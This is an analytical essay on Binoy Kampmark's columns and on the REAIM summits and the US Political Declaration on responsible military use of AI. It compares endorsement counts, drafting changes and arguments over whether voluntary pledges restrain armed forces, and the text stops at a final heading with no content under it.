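# Binoy Kampmark on the REAIM summits and the US Political Declaration on military AI

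## Kampmark, the summits and the Declaration

Binoy Kampmark is an Australian academic and columnist who lectures at RMIT University in Melbourne. RMIT University's staff profile, *Binoy Kampmark*, lists a Senior Lecturer position in the School of Global, Urban and Social Studies, interests in the overlap of law, international relations and history, and a 2004 Commonwealth Scholarship held at Selwyn College, Cambridge. Kampmark's columns appear in outlets such as Scoop in New Zealand, Dissident Voice, and On Line Opinion in Australia. Kampmark distrusts voluntary AI pledges from governments that are building military AI, partly because of who writes the rules and partly because armed forces that already trust the machines may not let a pledge slow them down.

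Two sets of agreements are an obvious test of that distrust. One comes from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series of intergovernmental meetings that began in The Hague in February 2023. The other is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States drafted and launched at the first summit. Kampmark's columns tend to address the subject indirectly. *Rishi Sunak’s AI Pitch*, published in Scoop in November 2023, is about the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on mostly civilian AI. Kampmark (2026) turned to weapons nearly three years later in *Autonomous weapons and killer robots*. Neither column is mainly about REAIM or the Political Declaration, so those two have to be judged on their own record.

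### Pledges, treaties and kinds of military AI

A treaty is legally binding. Once a state has signed it and ratified it under its own constitutional procedure, the other parties can demand redress for a breach. A state endorses a political pledge when its foreign ministry tells the summit's hosts that the country supports the text, usually without a vote in parliament. A government that later ignores the pledge owes nobody a legal remedy, though it risks embarrassment and perhaps the trust of the other endorsers. Newspapers often write that countries "signed" the REAIM documents, which makes the endorsements sound more formal than they are.

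Some of what the pledges contain, however, is already law. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, in the text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says military use of AI must comply with applicable international law. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already obliges armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm, whether or not their governments have endorsed anything about AI. A state that ignored that sentence of the Declaration might well break existing law, but the Declaration would add nothing to the legal case.

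Different forums handle different kinds of military AI. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. UN News (2025) describes such weapons in roughly this way, but cautions that states have never agreed on a definition. A decision-support system sifts data and proposes a target or a course of action, and a person formally decides. Kampmark's example is Lavender, which the Israeli military used early in the Gaza war to generate 37,000 individual targets.

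Since 2014, states have discussed rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). A ban resulting from those talks would probably not cover Lavender, because a person still approves each strike, however hastily. REAIM and the Political Declaration are broader. A US Defense Department article about the Declaration, reprinted in Defense and Munitions, describes military AI as including decision-support systems for commanders at all levels. Both initiatives therefore cover systems like Lavender, but neither has legal force, whereas the narrower CCW talks might produce a binding text.

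### The Hague, February 2023

The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the first summit, on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. The Dutch government reported about 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities, think tanks and civil society. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo that sent two researchers, reported 2,500 people from 100 countries, along with "80 government representatives", which could mean eighty delegations or eighty officials.

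The governments agreed on a 25-paragraph call to action (REAIM, 2023). Much of it consists of invitations and encouragements, and it sets no legal obligations. The Dutch government also announced a Global Commission to work out what responsible military AI requires in practice.

Later commentators put the number of endorsers at "more than 50" or "about sixty", and some reports go above sixty. The official list from the Government of the Netherlands (2023), dated the last day of the summit, has 57 names, including Palestine. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, published the following month, gives the same figure. The last paragraph of the call invites everyone else to join, so higher counts could include later endorsers.

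The United States, China, Britain and France are all on that list, so Russia is the only permanent member of the UN Security Council missing from it. India, which has one of the world's largest armies, is also missing, as are Israel and Ukraine, which were both at war by the end of the year. Austria is absent too, though hardly out of indifference, since it took a resolution on autonomous weapons to the UN General Assembly later in 2023.

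### The Political Declaration

On the second day in The Hague, the United States released its own text, the Political Declaration. Unlike the call to action, the Declaration was written by one government, which then sought support from others, and it is only for states. Both texts are non-binding.

States endorsed the Declaration months later, after the United States had revised the text. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), a commentary from a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, records that Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed it. The Bletchley summit, the subject of Kampmark's column, opened the same day. The column covers Harris's presence there and President Biden's executive order on AI, but not the Political Declaration.

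Because the Declaration was revised, some commentaries discuss a text that no longer applies. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published in an American Society of International Law journal on 30 October 2023, discusses the February version. The version that states later endorsed has ten measures, on matters such as testing, training and safeguards.

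Counts of the states endorsing the Declaration in November 2023 seem inconsistent, mostly because some include the United States and others don't. Fox Business' *US initiative for 'responsible' military use of AI picks up support* reports that Harris announced 31 nations, or 32 with the United States. By 13 November the State Department counted 45 foreign governments, or 46 states in all, and US Defense Department news carried by the 315th Airlift Wing soon reported 47. China was not among them. Wang, reporting for the *South China Morning Post*, cited analysts who thought Beijing was more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its own military options. That reading fits China's endorsement in February of a call to action that limited very little.

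The endorsing states then met for a first plenary on 19 and 20 March 2024, with 161 participants from 60 countries, according to the law firm Akin Gump's notice *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). By then 54 states had endorsed the Declaration, and the State Department listed 58 by late November 2024. At the plenary the endorsers planned three working groups under Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. These groups are supposed to keep meeting, which gave the Declaration more lasting structure than REAIM, whose summits end after two days.

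### Seoul, September 2024

South Korea held the second summit on 9 and 10 September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. According to Daum News' *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), it drew 1,952 participants from 96 countries, including 38 ministerial-level officials.

The 2024 summit produced the Blueprint for Action, twenty clauses on the effects of military AI on peace and security, on responsible use, and on future governance. The Blueprint is more specific than the call to action but no more binding. *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that 61 of the more than 90 states at the ministerial roundtable supported it. The 61 included the United States, as well as Ukraine and Pakistan, which are not on the Hague list.

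China sent a delegation and took part in the ministerial session, but declined to endorse the text. The fullest explanation is in Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, which attributes the refusal mainly to a passage, absent from the call to action, on keeping humans involved in decisions about using nuclear weapons. If that account is right, China withheld its endorsement once the text addressed a particular kind of weapon that it owns.

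After Seoul, the summits continued, but the Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. In 2024 a large majority, including the United States, adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain.

### A Coruña, February 2026

The third summit was due in the second half of 2025 and slipped to 4 and 5 February 2026, in the Spanish port of A Coruña. Eighty-five countries attended. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report, has 35 of them endorsing the outcome document, Pathways to Action, on the closing day. Neither the United States nor China did so. (The same report has China staying out of both earlier documents. For 2023 that is wrong, as the Dutch list shows.)

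The declaration had 35 endorsements on the first day, and more followed. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from an international affairs school in Singapore, counted 40 by 26 February. The undated running list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names, still well below Seoul's 61. RSIS also pointed out that the declaration was the first REAIM document that neither superpower endorsed.

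Delegates told Reuters that the drop came partly from governments that were unsure where relations between the United States and Europe were heading and did not want to sign joint texts. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, said some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which each government sees the case for restraint but fears holding back while an adversary does not. RSIS adds that the process lost momentum because of the delay.

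The two official lists allow a rough check of the transatlantic explanation. Of the 57 names from The Hague, 33 reappear in the Spanish list and 24 do not. The 24 include the United States and China, as well as Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, four NATO members that border Russia or its exclave of Kaliningrad and rely heavily on American protection. The pattern fits this explanation but does not prove it, since Finland and Norway also border Russia and both endorsed. Twelve names are new since The Hague, among them Austria, Ireland, Kenya and Ukraine.

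When RSIS published its commentary, nobody had announced a fourth summit.

### Where the United States stands now

It is fairly clear that the present administration no longer supports the Declaration in practice, but its formal position is less clear. Just Security reports that the Declaration's plenary and working groups stopped with the change of administration in 2025, but it mentions no formal withdrawal. A government can drop a political pledge without formally withdrawing, by no longer sending people to the meetings, and the text stays on foreign ministry websites with its endorsers' names attached.

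Other evidence points the same way. In October 2025 the United States voted against a new General Assembly resolution on military AI, after supporting the previous one, and told the other delegations that it risked "creating a global governance regime". The resolution only mandated three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. In Just Security's reading, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and accepts "any lawful use" as the limit. The United States sent a delegation to A Coruña, but Horowitz and Kahn observed in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that the American and Chinese delegations were both much smaller than in Seoul. They also used the past tense to describe the Declaration's capacity-building work, which offered help to less experienced militaries.

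Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) likewise describes a rapid move from multilateral leadership under Biden to a more isolationist position under Trump. Michael Horowitz directs Perry World House, so the report is not quite independent evidence. But the UN vote is public and hard to reconcile with active support for the Declaration. The Declaration is most likely dormant, meaning that the United States has not renounced it but no longer does anything with it.

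The remaining endorsers could in principle continue without the United States, which was to be only one of five countries chairing the working groups. Horowitz and Kahn would prefer that the REAIM summits take over the Declaration's capacity-building work, led by middle powers such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain. The two great powers would be invited, but the others would not wait for them to join.

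## What Kampmark's columns argue

Kampmark has criticised AI agreements or military AI in at least five columns: two from November 2023, one from April 2024, and one each from September and October 2026. No Kampmark column on the Hague or Seoul summits or the Political Declaration has turned up, so applying the criticism to them takes some inference. The columns are short and sarcastic and rely almost entirely on other people's reporting. Kampmark never sets out the argument step by step, but a fairly coherent one can be pieced together from the columns.

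### Who drafts the rules

The earlier of the two columns on the Bletchley summit, in Scoop, starts with the guest list, which included Google, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, OpenAI and Elon Musk. Kampmark took the event to be partly a British bid for AI business. The people AI already harms were mostly missing, a point Kampmark drew from a letter to Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, from more than 100 unions, rights groups, experts and other organisations. The signatories objected to a closed meeting about remote dangers from advanced models, attended by the companies that built those models and now wanted to change the rules. Kampmark's examples of more immediate harm include algorithms that reject loan applicants because of their postcode or fire workers.

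Sunak said it was too early for binding rules because governments first had to know exactly what they were legislating for. Kampmark's only reply was a joke that Musk must have been overjoyed. This is a weak rebuttal, since Sunak had a reasonable point about a technology that changes so quickly. But Kampmark clearly suspected that a government trying to attract AI companies has its own reasons to find regulation premature. He ended by saying that international structures such as the United Nations can be brittle and easy to manipulate, and by asking who would draft the rules.

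The complaint about closed doors doesn't apply well to REAIM. Companies, universities and civil society groups sent people to The Hague, so outsiders could at least attend, although only governments endorsed the call to action. The question about drafting applies much better to the Political Declaration, because its only author, the United States, was building military AI itself.

Harris announced the first endorsements of the Declaration on the day the Bletchley summit opened, so Kampmark could have made this point at the time. Neither of his Bletchley columns mentions the Declaration.

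In the Scoop column, Kampmark sided with critics who thought the summit too preoccupied with existential risk, the danger that AI might destroy humanity. Oddly, a few paragraphs later, Kampmark regretted China's limited role because some Chinese academics at the summit were more worried about existential risk than the governments were. The two positions are consistent if Kampmark's main concern was exclusion, regardless of who was excluded. That seems the most likely reading, because Kampmark's next column was about exclusion.

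### China and the atomic talks

In *Foolish exclusions*, a Dissident Voice column dated 11 November, Kampmark (2023) compared China's treatment at Bletchley with the debates after 1945 over how to control atomic energy. Kampmark conceded that the great powers were always going to put their own interests ahead of international regulation, but argued that it would still have been absurd to leave the Soviet Union out of the discussion. Britain invited China to Bletchley but kept the Chinese delegates out of most of the public events on the second day. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, explained that some sessions were for "like-minded countries". Kampmark thought this exclusion nearly as silly as shutting out the Soviets would have been.

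Liz Truss, a former prime minister, had wanted Sunak to withdraw China's invitation, arguing that no reasonable person could expect China to abide by anything agreed at the summit. Kampmark mocked the idea that only Beijing would use AI to control its population. He pointed to China's 2017 national AI plan, which called for laws and ethical rules on AI, though he admitted that some of the plan was bound to be aspirational. He gave Sunak some credit for replying that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power.

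None of this really answers Truss, whose objection was about compliance. A government can publish an ethics plan, attend every session and still ignore what it agreed to. Kampmark largely accepted this at the end of the column, saying that the worth of the Bletchley Declaration depends on what governments decide and whether they then observe it. This argument extends Truss's worry to every government, including the British and American ones, and is stronger than the column's reply to Truss.

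Kampmark's other evidence of rivalry was the American restrictions on chip exports. On 17 October 2023, two weeks before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced AI chips. It also added licensing requirements for shipments to 40 countries, to prevent resale to China, and told the chipmaker Nvidia to stop shipping two products to China without a licence. Kampmark read these measures as punishment for China's progress. He didn't discuss Washington's stated reason, which was to keep the chips from China's military, though doing so would have brought the column much closer to the subject of REAIM. The restrictions are very unlikely to have made Beijing more willing to trust American proposals on AI.

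The complaint that China was shut out is mostly wrong about REAIM. China endorsed the call to action in The Hague, and it attended the Seoul summit but chose not to endorse the Blueprint. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) reports that some 30 of the governments represented in Seoul did not back it either.

China signed the Bletchley declaration despite its restricted role at that summit, but refused the Blueprint after taking part at ministerial level. Two cases don't prove much, but Beijing seems to have cared less about access to the meeting than about what it was asked to agree to.

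Russia is a closer parallel to Kampmark's Soviet Union. The Korea Times (2024) reported that the organisers had not invited Russia to the Seoul summit or the one before it. Russia has a large nuclear arsenal and is fighting a war in which both sides depend on drones, so an agreement on military AI that excludes it is clearly incomplete. Kampmark came close to this point in an aside about Bletchley, where the guest list included Ukraine but not Russia.

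If excluding a rival power is a mistake, the REAIM hosts made it with Russia. But inviting Russia would not necessarily have produced a better pledge. The Soviet Union took part in the UN talks on atomic energy that began in 1946, and those talks still failed, so the analogy supports inviting a rival without showing that an agreement would follow.

### Trust in the machines

Kampmark has also written about the weapons themselves. *Death By Algorithm*, published in Scoop in April 2024, disputes the belief that AI will make war precise and spare civilians. Kampmark cites an investigation of Lavender, the Israeli targeting software, by the magazine +972 and the news site Local Call, which interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said they sometimes spent as little as 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, even though they knew the software was wrong about one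 time in ten.

Kampmark also cited a book by the commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200, who described humans as a "bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. He reported that the Israeli military denied using any AI system to identify terrorists and said it had only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, but he plainly didn't believe the denial.

Kampmark went further than the usual complaint that people trust computers too much. He ended the column by charging that the misidentification was willing and reckless, and that Israeli personnel consciously accepted enormous civilian casualties. Two of the officers had said that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, which by their account was the army's decision and not the software's.

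More than two years later, in *Autonomous weapons and killer robots*, Kampmark attributed the same conduct to "misplaced optimism, and laziness", a different explanation that calls for a different remedy. If officers trust the software too much, better testing and training could help, and the Political Declaration asks for both. If commanders knowingly accept many civilian deaths, training people on the software won't change much. The rules that matter then are those on proportionality in humanitarian law, which already bind the commanders. Kampmark didn't choose between the explanations, and both could be true of the same army.

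The September 2026 column is mainly about how little warnings about autonomous weapons have achieved. It begins with a joint appeal for new rules on these weapons from the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, who had made a similar appeal three years earlier. Kampmark found the new warning unremarkable. He also called some of the language of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, which launched in 2013, "fairly airy" and saw little meaningful progress of late. He wrote that the military's faith in its machines was "unshakeable" and that the careful human decision-maker was giving way to someone who simply consumed data.

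The most careful reasoning in the column comes from Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities. After someone activates an autonomous weapon, an enemy fighter may surrender, or civilians may walk into the area. Gisel asked how anyone could limit a weapon whose behaviour they couldn't predict. This is a good argument against unpredictable autonomous weapons, but it doesn't apply directly to Kampmark's main example, Lavender, because that system proposes targets for people to approve.

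Kampmark moved from autonomous weapons to Lavender without saying much about the change, presumably because human control seemed to be weakening in both. The difference matters for judging agreements, because a ban on autonomous weapons would probably not cover Lavender. Kampmark's best example therefore suits the voluntary agreements better than the ban that the campaigners want.

The column's evidence that campaigners have not won the binding rules they wanted suggests that military powers resist being bound. It doesn't show whether those powers ignore the non-binding rules they have endorsed. Lavender doesn't show this either, because Israel was not among the endorsers in The Hague.

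A month later, in *Perilous surrender*, Kampmark (2026) wrote that the Pentagon had "fallen, most heavily," for AI at almost every level of its operations. His evidence is uneven. He described the launch of GenAI.mil, a portal that gives the department's staff access to commercial chatbots, as the start of "full-throated cognitive surrender". But one of the portal's tools, ChatGPT Mil, keeps the files and conversations from long projects in one place, which seems weak evidence of surrender.

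A memorandum of January 2026 from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, is better evidence of the department's ambition because it comes from the department itself. In it, Hegseth tells the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force and to extend its lead over America's adversaries. Kampmark also quoted contracts under which AI companies help the Pentagon to understand and reduce the risks of future models. One stated purpose is to avoid "strategic surprise", so these risks seem to include an adversary getting ahead. That is very different from what the REAIM texts mean by responsible use.

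The strongest evidence is probably the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let its models run lethal autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Kampmark called this a minor hiccup, which understates it. Anthropic had set a limit on military AI that no law required, and the government punished the company for it. But the limit came from a supplier, and a government might treat its own promise differently.

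### The argument as premises

Applied to REAIM and the Political Declaration, the columns suggest roughly this argument:

1. A government that endorses a pledge takes on no legal obligation to keep it. *Inferred.* Kampmark wondered whether governments would observe what they agreed at Bletchley, and scoffed at Sunak's reluctance to legislate, but didn't discuss the legal force of pledges.
2. The governments that sponsor the pledges want the weapons. *Stated of the Pentagon, and of military establishments in general.* The step from there to the sponsors of REAIM is inferred, and the Dutch, South Korean and Spanish governments would each need separate evidence.
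3. Those governments write the rules, or narrow them. *Partly stated.* Kampmark raised it as a question about civilian AI at Bletchley. Extending it to military agreements is an inference.
4. So the pledges will not hold the sponsors back from anything they badly want to do. *Inferred.*

The conclusion doesn't follow from the three premises alone. Someone could accept them all and still think that a government will keep a pledge because it wants to avoid embarrassment or reassure its allies, or because its officers have written the pledge into their own procedures. The argument also needs the premise that all such pressures are too weak to matter when a government wants a weapon. Kampmark came closest to supplying this premise with the remark about the military's unshakeable faith, but asserted it more than argued for it, relying mainly on the Israeli and American cases. Kampmark and a defender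 of the pledges would probably disagree mostly about this premise.

The premises also conflict somewhat. If a government writes rules so mild that it loses nothing by keeping them, their lack of legal force hardly matters. Legal force matters when the rules require something difficult. A pledge can therefore fail because it is empty or because governments break it, and evidence of one failure is not evidence of the other. Kampmark distinguishes the two in the last line of *Foolish exclusions* by asking both what governments will decide and whether they will observe it. Judging by its text, the call to action from The Hague looks closer to an empty pledge, because it committed governments to so little.

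The Blueprint is harder to reconcile with Kampmark's argument. China refused to endorse it, apparently over a passage on nuclear weapons, even though the text is non-binding. The refusal suggests that governments expect even a voluntary pledge to have some downside for them, perhaps only criticism when they break it. This is some evidence against the view that such pledges have no downside, though it doesn't show that they restrain anyone in wartime.

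Kampmark didn't work out an alternative in the 2023 and 2024 columns. The nearest thing to one is a statement that the Chinese academics at Bletchley had signed, which Kampmark took from the *Financial Times*. It called for an international regulator, compulsory registration and auditing of advanced systems, instant shutdown procedures, and 30 per cent of developers' research budgets for safety. Kampmark seemed to approve of these demands but didn't defend them or explain how an auditor could inspect software that an army keeps secret. *Death By Algorithm* proposes no new rules.

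Kampmark remarks that international structures are brittle and easy to manipulate. That criticism also applies to treaties, the obvious remedy for a pledge without legal force. It is therefore unclear whether he objects to these pledges because they are voluntary, or doubts that rival governments would keep any agreement about weapons they want.

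## Whether voluntary pledges restrain armed forces

How governments design a pledge without legal force partly determines whether it changes what an army does. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, give three conditions that help such a norm spread: important states are willing to adopt it, compliance is verifiable, and somebody can enforce it. They also describe "norm signalling", where a state endorses a norm for its reputation, or to get into certain discussions, but carries on as before. These standards come partly from inside the REAIM process, since Sweijs advises the secretariat of the Global Commission that the Dutch government set up at the first REAIM summit.

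REAIM and the Political Declaration did well on adoption, at least until 2025. They do badly on the other two conditions.

### What an endorsing state undertakes

The documents have the same legal status, but their provisions differ considerably. The table includes Pathways to Action, the 2026 text, for comparison.

| | Call to action (2023) | Declaration (November 2023) | Blueprint (2024) | Pathways to Action (2026) |
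|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review | No mention | "Appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" | Encourage review procedures | Conduct reviews of AI-enabled weapons, in line with existing obligations |
| Testing | A warning about adopting AI without enough of it | Rigorous testing throughout a system's life | Commit to discussing test protocols | Promote testing and build it into policy and procurement |
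| Senior oversight | Human oversight in general | Senior officials oversee high-consequence systems | Commit to discussing national oversight | Encourage a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer |
| Training | Recognise the need for it | Train the people who use or approve a system | Commit to discussing training programmes | Structured training before operational use |
| Deactivation | No mention | One example of a safeguard | No mention | No mention |

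The REAIM call to action requires the least. Its closest thing to a promise about endorsers' own conduct is that they "will work to ensure" that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions, so a defence ministry could endorse all 25 paragraphs without changing any of its procedures.

The Declaration is firmer than its reputation suggests. Its ten measures use the word "should", but in a separate list at the end, the endorsing states declare that they "will" implement the measures and release "appropriate information" about how they do so. Its weakness is that six of the ten measures contain "appropriate" or "appropriately", and each government decides for itself what is appropriate. Some of this flexibility is reasonable, because the Declaration covers both payroll software and missiles, which don't need equally rigorous testing. But it also allows a government with low standards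 to report that it has met them.

REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), the full text of the Blueprint, is weaker than the Declaration on all five matters in the table, although it came later. Its endorsers commit only to further discussion of testing, oversight and training. It also includes an assurance that work on responsible AI does not hamper military research and development. The Blueprint goes further on human control, where its endorsers acknowledge a need for "appropriate human involvement", including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force.

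None of the documents creates an inspector, a deadline for reports or a penalty. Under the Declaration, a system's methods and data should be auditable, but only by the endorsing state's own defence personnel. The Lieber Institute commentary confirms that the drafters did not intend outsiders to conduct these audits. The 2026 REAIM text calls for audit trails and incident reporting, and suggests that governments share information and explore visits to one another's facilities where national security allows.

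Sweijs and Romansky accept that military secrecy makes verification difficult, but they think it is still possible. They cite a joint exercise in which Norway and the United Kingdom worked out how to verify the dismantling of a mock nuclear weapon. Software is probably harder to verify than a count of warheads, because an update can change a targeting system the day after the inspector leaves.

### From twelve points to ten

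The United States revised the Declaration between February and November 2023 to win endorsements. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, judged that the changes were improvements or very minor, apart from the loss of a clause on nuclear weapons. Some are improvements, since the November version says that training should reduce automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily, and that a system's methods should be transparent to defence personnel as well as auditable.

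Other changes weakened the text, and not all of them look minor. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces the February points, which makes the comparison easy:

- In February, states were to design systems with "the ability to disengage or deactivate" them if they misbehaved. By November this ability was only an example of a possible safeguard.
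- The February text asked personnel to exercise appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment". The November text keeps the care and drops the rest of the phrase, though the measure on training still mentions "context-informed judgments".
- Senior officials were to oversee "all" high-consequence systems. The word "all" has gone.
- States were to "adopt, publish, and implement" principles. They now adopt and implement them.

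The revision moved the promise of continued discussions to the list of commitments at the end, though Depp also wrote that it had abandoned the promise. It did drop a line about applying the practices to exports of military AI.

Under the nuclear clause, states should keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already made the same commitment in a 2022 working paper, according to SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm.

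According to Depp, the clause was removed because many of the signatories did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. Its removal changed little in practice for the United States, because American nuclear policy already contained the commitment. But the clause would have extended the commitment beyond the three countries that had already made it, and Depp thought the commitment important enough to pursue elsewhere, starting with the five permanent members of the Security Council.

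The Seoul Blueprint repeated the clause nearly word for word and added a phrase about "the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", presumably to satisfy the states that had objected the year before. China apparently withheld its endorsement because of this passage. The A Coruña text does not mention nuclear weapons.

### The case for pledges

The fullest defence of the Declaration is the Lieber Institute commentary by Shawn Steene and Chris Jenks. Both were Pentagon advisers, Steene had helped to develop the text, and they said openly that they were promoting it. Their main legal point is that endorsing the Declaration's list of good practices doesn't excuse states from any of their existing obligations under humanitarian law.

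They argue that endorsement is supposed to lead to work inside defence ministries. For example, the Pentagon already required senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, and the Declaration's measure on senior oversight asks other governments to do something similar. If a ministry set up such a review, it would probably affect more decisions than a treaty its government never ratified.

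This is plausible, but Steene and Jenks don't name a country that changed its procedures because of the Declaration, and they could hardly have done so less than two weeks after the first endorsements. Much of the text restates American or NATO policy, so the United States and its closest allies had little to change. Depp, who supported the Declaration, acknowledged that an agreement among those who already agree "is simply writing down an existing norm". Any real effect would have to come from the other endorsers, and the meetings meant to help them stopped in 2025.

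Speed is another argument for pledges, though Steene and Jenks do not make it. It comes more from Horowitz and Kahn, who complain of the "glacial pace" of UN talks while armies are already fielding the technology. The Declaration went from first draft to 32 endorsing states in under nine months, whereas states at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons took more than a decade to agree to start drafting a text.

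Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024) adds that experience with drone warfare suggests policy guidance, rules of engagement and codes of conduct may work better in practice than formal regulation. Unlike a summit pledge, an army's rules of engagement bind its soldiers, and a commander can punish those who break them. The drone example therefore supports pledges only where a government turns them into orders.

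Some people have even worried that the Declaration would restrain armies too much. *The law and the U.S.' new declaration on military uses of AI* (2023), a post on a Duke University law blog, warns the United States against accepting limits that the law doesn't require, because an enemy with its own AI would not accept them. That worry makes sense only if a voluntary text can bind armies in practice. But the post is only evidence of expectations on one military lawyer's blog, not of how armies behaved.

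### The objections

The Arms Control Association responded in *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), published the day the United States released the first version. Michael Klare, a senior fellow there, called the principles commendable but said that any state could endorse them, claim to be following them and "then violate them with impunity". He is right about the text, and the November revision did not change this. But Klare was describing what a state could do, and so little has been published about implementation that outsiders cannot easily tell whether any endorser has broken the Declaration.

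The Stop Killer Robots campaign was much harsher. Its government relations manager, Ousman Noor, called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years", Gizmodo reported. The campaign objected that the text prohibits nothing. It doesn't ban weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and it doesn't limit how long or over what area a weapon may operate. All of this is also true of the November text. The Australian group Safe Ground pointed out that the call to action doesn't even mention autonomous weapons.

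Noor also claimed that the Declaration was an attempt to undermine work on a treaty. The evidence for this is mixed. The United States opposed a binding agreement while promoting the Declaration, and the Arms Control Association traced the Declaration to pressure in Geneva for a ban. But other governments have endorsed pledges and still wanted a treaty. Spain supported negotiations on a binding instrument and later hosted a REAIM summit, and Austria leads the treaty effort at the UN while endorsing the Declaration.

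The voluntary texts may even help the treaty. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies' *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (2025) reports that the Geneva experts were considering including some of these principles in their own instrument, which might be binding. The note also warns that some governments consider the term "responsible AI" politically charged, and that it could damage consensus.

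The term also has no agreed meaning. Opinio Juris' *'Responsible AI' in the Military Domain*, a commentary on the Hague summit, argues that this vagueness lets each state define responsibility to suit itself, and lets some appear to act while avoiding legal rules. It quotes the researchers Vincent Boulanin and Dustin Lewis, who found the concept "more or less an empty shell". This is a strong criticism of the call to action but less fair to the Declaration, which at least says that responsibility includes testing, training and defined uses, even if it leaves the standards open.

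Michael Schmitt, a leading scholar of the law of armed conflict quoted in the Duke post, broadly approved of the Declaration but worried that governments would treat everything in it as optional. States already have a legal duty to review new weapons, for example, and commanders must already understand the systems they use. A ministry that sees legal reviews in a list of voluntary best practices may conclude that it can skip them. Schmitt wanted a sentence saying that some of the norms are also law. The November version opens with a broader statement that military AI must comply with international law, but it doesn't identify which of the ten measures are already compulsory.

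### Did firmer wording drive the great powers away?

The three summit texts became more specific about legal review. The call to action omits it, the Blueprint encourages states to develop procedures for it, and Pathways to Action asks states to conduct it. The two largest military powers both endorsed the first text, only the United States endorsed the second, and neither endorsed the third. It looks as though each increase in precision led one of them to withhold its support.

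The American part of this explanation is weak. The United States had put legal reviews, testing and training into its own Declaration in 2023, in terms about as demanding as those of 2026. If Schmitt is right, governments were already obliged to conduct the legal reviews. It is hard to believe that Washington stayed out in 2026 because of commitments it had earlier asked dozens of other countries to accept. The new administration's open dislike of global governance explains the absence much better.

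China's refusal is harder to explain. If the nuclear passage had been its only objection in Seoul, it could have signed in A Coruña, where the passage was gone. It didn't, so it probably had some other reason, either from the start or by 2026. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the summit, in which the ministry calls for human control of weapons and a larger UN role but does not explain the refusal.

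The same article summarises the explanations of Jin Liang, a *Beijing Daily* reporter, who wrote that China found principles such as "responsible use" too vague, feared that the rules would lock in the West's technological lead, and needed room to develop its own military AI. The first and last reasons conflict, because a government that wants room to develop weapons should prefer a vague text to a specific one. As a journalist, Jin also may not have known what decided the matter.

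Smaller states complicate the pattern further. Total support rose slightly between The Hague and Seoul, even though the Blueprint was more detailed, and fell only in 2026, when relations between Washington and Europe were strained and the summit had been delayed. Some direct evidence does suggest that detail puts governments off. A UN adviser said this about the 2026 text, and at Seoul another UN researcher, Giacomo Persi Paoli, told the Carnegie Council's author that going "too fast, too soon" risked many countries not wanting to engage. The trade-off between detail and support is probably real, but its size is impossible to determine from three summits when so much else was changing.

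In the Bletchley columns, Kampmark seemed to want both firm rules and China's involvement. These aims are compatible if involvement means taking part in the drafting. They conflict if the rules require China's agreement, because China and every other military power can then insist on milder ones. A critic who wants both has to say which matters more when they conflict. Since China publicly supports human control, one modest way to find out how far it would go is to present it with a precise text on that single point at the UN.

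### The treaty route

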